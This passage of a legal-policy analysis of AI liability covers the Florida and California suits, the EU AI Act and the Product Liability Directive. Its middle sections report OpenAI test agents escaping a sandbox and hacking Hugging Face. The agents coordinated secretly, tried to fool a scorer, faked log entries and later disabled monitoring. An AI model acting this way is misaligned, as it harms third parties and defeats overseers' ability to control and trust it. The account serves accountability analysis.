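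Most people who use ChatGPT come to no harm, and many presumably benefit. Under Florida law, a practice is unfair only if its benefits do not outweigh the injury. The state claims that the dangers outweigh "any benefits of having an available AI chatbot". It may not need such an extreme position, because a court can instead consider a particular safeguard. ChatGPT could stop discussing methods of suicide after the first warning sign, or alert a parent, and still give a student the same help with homework.

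Florida's complaint is vague about how OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT differently. Florida suggests leaving out the harmful features and listening to OpenAI's own scientists, but the second suggestion isn't a design. The plaintiffs in the Tesla case made more specific proposals, such as a longer lockout for inattentive drivers.

Even a specific safeguard can do harm. If an alert system wrongly flagged only 0.1% of 800 million users each week, it would raise 800,000 false alarms. Some would just annoy people, but others would reveal a teenager's private conversation to a parent who might react badly. Fear of that could discourage teenagers from talking about suicide. OpenAI would have to choose a threshold for alerts, as Amsterdam did for its welfare model, and a court could then ask who chose it and what they knew.

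## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, 2026: harm done during testing

The lawsuits over ChatGPT concern a product that OpenAI had released, but its models have also caused harm during testing. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face had no part in the test. Agents are models set up to carry out long tasks with little human direction. OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability and had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet, but the agents got out.

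OpenAI built the models, chose the test and ran it on its own computers, so it was both developer and deployer, as Uber was in Tempe. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also reached five customer datasets (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

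### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's 26 August report shows that staff noticed trouble at least three times before the break-in. In May, agents in separate training runs began leaving one another notes in software that OpenAI had provided for installing packages. By 26 May some had used the same software to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents going online without permission.

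On 27 June a security tool flagged activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking test, and found that the agents were using the shared software to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In its account of that day, OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

The agents kept going until the shared software failed under the load late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the failure found signs of a takeover with full administrator powers. They took the software offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, closed the holes they knew about and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight, and by 11 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

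The advice of 27 June is easier to understand than the restart. Hacking is expected in a hacking test, so anyone who saw signs of it during a run could assume it was part of the test. By 5 July that explanation no longer fitted, because the takeover affected a service that was not a target. Staff seem to have treated the takeover as a software flaw they could patch rather than as evidence of what the agents would do next.

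OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance when they dealt with the July failure. Yet one team had seen it in May, and on-call staff had identified it in June. This is the problem of many hands inside a single company. Some people at OpenAI had information that should have delayed the restart, but it apparently did not reach the leaders who needed it.

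It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the tests. The on-call staff gave advice. OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights", including who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. With hindsight, it concedes, "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

Matthias's responsibility gap hardly applies here. By the time the tests resumed, OpenAI's staff had seen agents get past their limits in both training and testing, though nobody there could have predicted the exact route the agents took into Hugging Face. OpenAI was in much the same position as the driver with epilepsy, who knew the risk when she set off.

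OpenAI deliberately made the technical controls weaker than those on its public products. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability. This was a better reason than Uber had for disabling the Volvo's factory brakes. But both companies then depended more heavily on the protections that remained, Uber on Vasquez and OpenAI on the sealed environment and the staff who answered its alarms.

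OpenAI says its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but alerts had already reached staff on 27 June and 5 July, and another would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the run.

### How Hugging Face learned who was responsible

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know during the attack that its agents were hacking Hugging Face. The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

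On 19 July OpenAI received an alert that a group of agents was interfering with its internal systems. While investigating this separate problem, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, and it recognised two of the credentials as ones it had replaced after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. It learned who was responsible a week after the attack ended.

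California's lawsuit says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it of the attack. OpenAI's report says its own alert came first and the two companies made the connection together. The difference matters for judging how well OpenAI's monitoring worked, but in both accounts the monitoring missed the attack while it was happening.

Further details emerged over the following months:

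| Date (2026) | Who disclosed it | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Someone had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Its own agents were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI | Which software the agents had exploited to get online |
| 5 August | OpenAI | The agents had coordinated through a message board |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators | Detailed accounts of the attack and, from OpenAI, the earlier warnings |
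| 16 November | California | OpenAI had reported more than 80 losses of control to the state |

In its first account, Hugging Face did not name the software that OpenAI later identified on 28 July. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that outsiders needed more information from every organisation involved.

### What METR was allowed to investigate

OpenAI invited METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

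OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public.

The 700 attackers were a small share of the agents OpenAI launched (3.5% if it launched 20,000). But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The earlier upper bound on a chatbot's failure rate assumed that failures were independent. That assumption fails when agents can communicate, because hundreds of others can use what one agent discovers. Thousands of clean runs by isolated agents would therefore be weak evidence of how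 connected agents might behave.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had concluded that they wanted the answers to the test. Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. ExploitGym's developers estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its targets. The agents also spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

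That makes the test's design part of the cause, a possibility OpenAI had asked the investigators to consider. It does not shift much responsibility to ExploitGym's developers, because OpenAI chose the test and the environment in which it ran. Impossible tasks may encourage agents to cheat, but OpenAI was still responsible for keeping the agents inside that environment.

The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI set the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records METR reviewed date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could not question the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most extremely long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of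 the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The records were also imperfect, because agents had faked some of the entries about their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes that investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. The difficulty in the Tesla case was that the developer had the only copy of the data, whereas here the developer supplied the data but the system under investigation had altered some of it.

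OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They admit that they made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their findings.

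METR had called for broader investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed the terms with OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outsiders to trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and check whether a developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI included neither task. It also didn't cover how the staff handled the warnings, so the public account of the decisions of 27 June and 7 July comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

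The NTSB could not punish Uber either, but it is a public body that decides for itself what to investigate, while METR depended on an invitation. METR was not a forum in Bovens's terms, because OpenAI did not have to answer its questions and faced no consequences if it refused. METR's findings can still help a forum that can require answers and impose consequences. California's complaint repeats METR's figures of about 1,200 and 700 agents, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

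### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym and, on 25 July, halted all training and use of the research model and others derived from it. It has since tightened internet access across its research systems, put high-risk models behind two separate layers of network isolation, and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning to training runs and evaluations. Before the break-in, it had focused that monitoring on models its staff used for coding.

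The most useful change may be that OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it, whereas the new rule would require them to justify continuing. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

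Some pauses under the rule will interrupt expensive research unnecessarily, so staff may feel pressure to call an ambiguous alert a false alarm. Whether they resist will depend partly on who reviews their decisions. The reviewers OpenAI describes are its own safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board.

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to California's complaint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed it on 1 October.

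### California's suit

State officials began to act within two weeks of OpenAI's first disclosure. In early August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced the state's part in the effort in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which wrongly described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released". The error suggests how readily people assume that a model must be released before it can hurt anyone.

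California opened its own investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued in San Francisco on 16 November. The defendants are the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC. California has not named any executive, whereas Florida named Sam Altman in its lawsuit over ChatGPT.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two kinds of claim. The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public by saying it kept such tests under strict control. The second is public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

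No court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI has admitted some of the facts behind them, but not the conclusions that California draws:

| Issue | What OpenAI has admitted | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The break-in | Its agents did it, although nobody at OpenAI intended it | The attack was "entirely foreseeable" |
| Warnings | Some early signals could have triggered an earlier response | OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped |
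| Monitoring | It had focused on internal coding, not research runs | OpenAI broke its own safety policies and misled the public about its oversight |
| Cooperation | It has given the state information and will continue to | OpenAI stonewalled and did not substantially comply with the subpoena |

The claim about misleading statements looks more straightforward, because a court can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with what it has since admitted about its monitoring. Public nuisance is harder to establish because California has to show a danger to the public at large, and a break-in at one company normally harms only that company. The state argues that anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer could be the next victim.

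That argument depends heavily on the number of other incidents. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. California says the other incidents include attacks on public information websites and on foreign government databases that hold health records.

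If the figures are right, at least 53 incidents had not been made public. They may not all resemble the attack on Hugging Face, since "loss of control" could cover anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to a serious break-in. OpenAI could clarify this by describing the incidents. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that the company did not provide the details his office requested. According to the complaint, the state received mostly blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

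California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return any money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted one violation for each person, the total would be $5 billion. The court orders are probably the more important remedy unless the judge uses a method closer to the second.

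Penalties go to public funds, so Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover the cost of investigating the break-in and rebuilding its systems.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Tesla made a similar argument when it said that few carmakers restricted driver assistance to suitable roads. The argument has some merit, because a court order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to run the same tests. But it also partly helps California, because the danger was easier to foresee if every lab knew that models under test might misbehave in this way. California's case also rests on what OpenAI did after its staff had seen warnings, and other labs' difficulties do not explain why the tests resumed on 7 July.

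### When somebody else runs the test

Models from Anthropic and Google have also gained unintended internet access during tests, through environments that outside testers had set up. Developers, regulators and METR itself want more outside testing, so it will become more common for one organisation to build a model and another to contain it.

The developer knows what the model can do, which safeguards it has removed and whether earlier versions have tried to escape. The evaluator knows how its network is set up and is the first to see an alarm. If they don't share this information, the evaluator may prepare for a much weaker model than the one it receives, and the developer may assume that somebody else has checked for a way out.

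It seems reasonable for the evaluator and the developer each to answer for what they control. The evaluator should answer for a badly configured network, and the developer for handing over a model without its safeguards before checking that the evaluator could contain it. They should agree in advance who watches the run and who tells a victim, and either should be able to stop the run. OpenAI's experience suggests that the authority to stop a test needs particular care, since it was unclear even within one company.

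An injured outsider should not have to work out this division before being paid. The developer could pay first and settle the blame with the evaluator later, much as insurers do under the UK's rules for self-driving cars. Most evaluators are far smaller than the labs whose models they test, and a single large claim could put one out of business. If evaluators bore all the risk, many would refuse to test the most dangerous models, leaving the labs to check themselves. But if evaluators bore none, they would have less reason to secure their networks.

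### The European research exemption

The European Commission must first decide whether the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, applies to such tests. The Act sets duties for companies that put AI systems and models on the European market, but it excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into use. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. The research model behind most of the attack seems to fit this description, since OpenAI never intended to release it.

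One of the two main arguments against applying the exemption is that it does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were real. This argument probably fails, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape is not a planned trial.

The other argument is about GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5% of the agents. OpenAI sells versions of that model. Developers of the most capable models on the European market must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against security failures and report serious incidents. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market when the tests took place, OpenAI would find it hard to call them pre-release research. It could reply that it tested a version without the usual filters, which was not the version it sold. Even if the Commission won the argument,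 these duties would directly cover only a small part of the attack.

The exemption limits what the Commission can do under the AI Act, but a company must still comply with other laws, such as those on data protection and unauthorised access to computers.

The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that by mid-October 2026 the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. It also noted that some lawyers think the exemption means the Act does not cover such tests. In early December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Formal proceedings would probably force the Commission to take a position on the exemption.

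### Why release is the wrong place to start

There are good reasons to begin most duties at release. A university that builds a small model for an experiment should not have to do the same paperwork as a company with millions of customers. Strict product liability similarly usually starts when a company sells or supplies a product, because the public has little contact with it before then. Heavy rules on testing could also discourage labs from looking for dangerous abilities, and a lab that does not look may unknowingly release a dangerous model.

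These reasons assume that a model under test can affect only the people testing it. That is true of an ordinary prototype on a workbench, but not of Uber's car on a public road or of agents that could get onto the internet on their own. A narrower rule could apply when a developer runs a model that can break into other computers, whether or not the developer plans to release it. It could require only securing the test, naming someone who can stop it and promptly telling anyone it harms. The rule would not affect a small university experiment.

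Testing can be more dangerous than public use. OpenAI had removed filters for the test that are present in the version of GPT-5.6 Sol customers use. The investigators believe those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. A law that applies only from release would not cover the version that broke into Hugging Face.

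## Laws that assign liability: California and the European Union

When an AI system on the market hurts someone, the company behind it can argue that the system produced the harmful result by itself, so no person or company did anything wrong. This defence is a legal version of Matthias's responsibility gap, and it has had little success in court so far.

### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its rules required him to apply before the flight. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

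*AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and liability, reports that Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and that Moffatt should have followed a link to the correct policy. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees. It found Air Canada negligent for not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

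The decision does not bind other courts, and the argument was unusually weak. A chatbot has no money, so if the tribunal had accepted the argument, Moffatt would have had nobody to collect from.

Google had a more plausible defence in Munich, where it argued that its AI was only passing on content from other people's websites. The judgment, LG München I (2026), dates from 28 May 2026 and concerns a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary above the results then answered "yes" and described dubious business practices. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

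German courts normally require search engine operators to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because the internet would be almost unusable without search engines and operators cannot check every page they list. The Munich court refused to extend this leniency to AI summaries. Google's summary contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and only Google could influence the algorithms that wrote it. Google could also have compared the summary with its sources. The websites had never made the new claims, so nobody would be liable for them if Google were not.

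Google replied that users can check the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court held that users' ability to check a false statement does not excuse it, and added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to verify it.

The ruling is limited to an interim injunction and awards no damages. It forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 each time it does. The court suggested that Google's duty to check a summary might begin only when someone complains. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained in early February and a search eight days later still produced a similar text.

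That open question matters at Google's scale. In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of 10%. The estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but even a tenth of that number would be far too many for people to check. If the duty begins with a complaint, Google has to check only the summaries somebody reports.

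Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026). Three other German courts, in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, have reached similar conclusions under different laws, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could still overturn this line of cases.

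### California bars the defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers the company that trained a model, a firm that adapted it and a hospital that uses it, and probably also a nurse who uses it at work.

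The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defence, so the law was a precaution. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. To address this, the final text states that defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and present evidence that somebody else was at fault.

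These exceptions are wide. OpenAI's main arguments against Adam Raine's parents are that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he misused it, and neither depends on the barred defence.

A defendant in a negligence case generally answers only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. A developer that can no longer argue "the AI did it by itself" could therefore argue "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do it", which is nearly the same defence. This argument at least opens the developer to questions about what it tested and which complaints it had received, and it should get weaker the longer a system has been in use.

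The right to point to other people's fault lets a developer blame its customers, as Workday does. But a nurse who had little control over a system also needs that right to avoid becoming a "moral crumple zone", the person who takes the blame when the system fails.

AB 316 does not make anything easier to prove. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded this and said it would have preferred a full liability law for AI.

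### Duties under the EU's AI Act

AB 316 matters only after someone has sued. The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anyone gets hurt. The strictest ones cover "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Others are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Act divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer:

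| Stage | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Identify and reduce risks, test against measures chosen in advance, run a quality management system, and design the system so that a person can oversee it | Assign competent, trained people who have the authority to overrule it |
| During use | Collect and analyse data on how it performs, and correct faults | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
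| After a serious incident | Investigate, and report to the regulator, normally within 15 days | Tell the developer and the regulator immediately |

The deployer must also stop using a system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. In most cases the developer checks its own compliance before selling the system. Biometric systems are the only ones on the high-risk list that may need a check by an outside body, although medical devices often need one under their own rules.

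The division looks sensible, because each party must do what it is best placed to do. But the deployer's part depends heavily on human oversight, which was unreliable in the experiments described earlier unless reviewers had time, independent evidence and relevant expertise.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for high-risk uses and a year later for regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

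- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage
- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices

The duties do not apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly. If the system is meant for public authorities, its developer and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Developers therefore have a reason to sell a system early and then avoid major changes to it, including ones that would make it safer.

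A company that breaks these rules will face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to the person the company injured. The court in LG München I noted that the Act lets people complain to a regulator but leaves other remedies to other laws.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The most important of those other laws is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a directive from 1985 and covers products that companies first put on the market from 9 December 2026. (The original wording said "after 9 December", which left products launched on that day under neither directive. The EU corrected it in May 2026.)

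Liability under the Directive is strict. Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. If the developer is outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the product's importer or the developer's authorised representative. The Directive exempts free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially.

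The preamble adds that information is not a product, which could complicate cases about chatbots. A court would have to decide whether a dangerous answer is a defect in the software or merely bad information, much as American courts are trying to separate ChatGPT's design from its words.

#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it is not as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The European Union explains in the preamble that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that manufacturers must allow for foreseeable lapses, such as a user losing concentration or a child acting immaturely. These points would have helped the plaintiffs against both Tesla and OpenAI.

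The preamble also covers cases like Matthias's lift. A manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. However, it does not have to pay if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available at the time; proving that it was unaware of the defect itself is not enough.

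Manufacturers could traditionally also avoid liability by proving that a defect appeared only after the sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software or an update under the manufacturer's control, or from its failure to supply an update that the product needed to stay safe.

#### What the injured person must prove

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and can require the defendant to present that evidence in an understandable form.

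The court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions.

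The presumption about safety rules connects the Directive to the AI Act, because a court could presume that a product was defective if its developer skipped a test the Act requires. A developer cannot breach the Act's duties before they apply, so by postponing them, the EU has also made it harder for some injured people to prove their claims in the meantime.

#### Other people's mistakes

Under the Directive, a third party's fault does not reduce a manufacturer's liability. In the Miami case, Florida law limited Tesla to its own 33% share of the victims' losses. The Directive would have made Tesla liable for the whole $129 million and left it to seek the driver's share from him. Tesla would not have owed punitive damages, which the Directive doesn't provide for. The injured person's own fault can reduce a claim, but a company can't reduce it through terms of use such as OpenAI's statement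 that users rely on ChatGPT's answers at their own risk.

#### Progress on national laws

A directive works through national laws, which every member state must have in force by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, and Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt theirs in the autumn. Seven more had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the Directive against a private company, though judges should interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

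The national laws will also differ. Finland, for example, does not let manufacturers escape liability by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany generally does. Finland and Sweden have also proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

### A triage system injures a patient

Suppose that in January 2028 a company starts selling European hospitals a triage system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. In June the company sends out an update to reduce false alarms, and the new version wrongly ranks some heart attacks without chest pain as minor. A woman having such a heart attack waits four hours instead of 30 minutes and suffers permanent heart damage. The nurse on duty sees the low ranking and does not change it.

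| Law | What the developer owes | What the hospital owes | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Testing the update, monitoring its results and correcting it | Competent oversight, logs, and reports to the developer and regulator | Nothing, but the Act pays her nothing |
| Product Liability Directive | Compensation if the system was defective, however careful the developer was | Usually nothing, unless it substantially modified the system itself | Defect, damage and causal link, with help from disclosure and the presumptions |
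| National negligence law | Compensation if it was careless | Compensation if it or its staff were careless | Carelessness, damage and causal link |
| AB 316, if this happened in California | No new payment, but it cannot blame the AI's autonomy | The same | Everything that an ordinary claim requires |

(The system is probably a medical device too, in which case the developer would report her injury under medical device law.)

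Her best claim is against the developer under the Directive. She would ask for the test results from before and after the update. The court would presume a defect if the developer refused to hand them over, or if she showed that the developer broke the AI Act by failing to test the update properly on patients like her. The nurse's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes.

She could also sue the hospital for negligence. That claim would be much stronger if staff had already complained about the new version, or if the hospital gave its nurses only ten seconds to check each ranking.

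Causation could be the hardest part, because some patients suffer heart damage even when doctors treat them promptly. Suppose that 20% of patients like her suffer this damage after 30 minutes and 35% after four hours. Of every 100 patients who wait four hours, 35 suffer damage, but 20 of them would have suffered it anyway. The chance that the delay caused her injury is therefore

(0.35 − 0.20) / 0.35 = 43%

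A court could reject all 35 claims if it requires proof that the delay more likely than not caused the damage, even though the update injured 15 of the claimants. The chance that the delay caused a claimant's damage generally exceeds 50% only if the delay more than doubles the risk. Under the Directive, however, once she has established the defect, the court should presume that it caused her heart damage, since such damage is a typical result of late treatment. The developer would then use the same figures to argue that she would probably have suffered the damage anyway. It is hard to predict how courts will treat that argument.

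If the hospital had bought the system in 2025, the 1985 directive would normally apply, without the new rules on disclosure and presumptions. But the law treats a product as new after a "substantial modification". An update can qualify if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee. The patient would argue that the June update was a major change, and the developer would call it routine maintenance. They would argue similarly about whether the update triggered the AI Act's duties.

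### Harm without injury

Suppose the update also made women wait 20 minutes longer than men with equally urgent conditions, and nearly all of them recovered fully. Those who did could claim nothing under the Directive, because it compensates only individuals, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and loss of data that they do not use for work. Its preamble excludes discrimination, invasions of privacy and purely financial losses unless they come with damage of this kind.

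The women would have to rely on laws against discrimination, and each would know only her own waiting time. The AI Act requires the developer to look for bias in its data. The European Union now also allows deployers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, but it does not require them to look.

Many of the best-known harms from automated systems fall outside the Directive for the same reasons. The Dutch parents mainly lost money, as did Moffatt. A rejected job applicant has no physical injury, and the Munich publishers and Hugging Face are companies.

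A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, would have filled part of this gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people bring negligence claims over AI, including claims about discrimination. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

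Calls to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act amendments, replied that the Act already provides a full set of rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, takes a similar view.

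The Product Liability Directive will treat AI that injures someone much like an exploding charger, so van Sparrentak's comparison mostly supports a law that the EU already has. In reply, Kokalari overlooks that the AI Act provides no compensation and that its main duties start in December 2027 at the earliest. The gaps in liability law are harm without injury, harm to businesses, and harm from systems that were never on the market, such as the model in the Hugging Face attack.

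### Negligence or strict liability?

A new law would have to choose between negligence and strict liability, or combine them. The usual argument for negligence liability is that it rewards care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee argued that companies invest in safety measures and thorough testing when they can be liable for careless design, testing or deployment. A developer that does everything reasonable owes no damages, so it has a clear standard to meet.

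Negligence cases also require a court to examine what the company did. Under strict liability, the company's care is legally irrelevant, so a court may never hear who approved a release. In the Miami trial, what Tesla knew mattered mainly because the plaintiffs also sought punitive damages.

A less familiar argument for negligence is that strict liability can penalise the safer option. Suppose the nurses at a group of hospitals make 300 serious triage errors a year, 60 of them through carelessness, and an AI system would make only 100. The hospitals pay only for the nurses' 60 careless errors. If the law made someone pay for every error by the AI, that would be 100 errors, so switching would cost more even though it prevented 200 errors. The Product Liability Directive reduces this penalty by requiring a defect. A court might decide that a system with a third of the nurses' errors is as safe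 as the public can expect, but it might also expect more from a machine.

The best argument for strict liability is that carelessness is very hard to prove from outside the company. Suppose a test costs €2 million and would prevent harm worth €3 million. If the victims could always prove that skipping the test was careless, the developer would run it, to avoid paying €3 million. But if they could prove it only half the time, skipping the test would cost the developer €1.5 million on average, and it would save money by not testing. Under strict liability, it would owe the full €3 million and would run the test. (This assumes that the victims can prove the defect and the causal link, which strict liability does not guarantee.)

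Strict liability also works before anyone has agreed what careful AI development looks like. Courts in negligence cases often look at what the rest of an industry does, which helps a careless company if its competitors are careless too. Strict liability spreads the cost of accidents as well. If a triage system causes €10 million of harm over 5 million uses, the developer can add €2 to the price of each use, whereas one patient with permanent heart damage has nobody to share the loss with.

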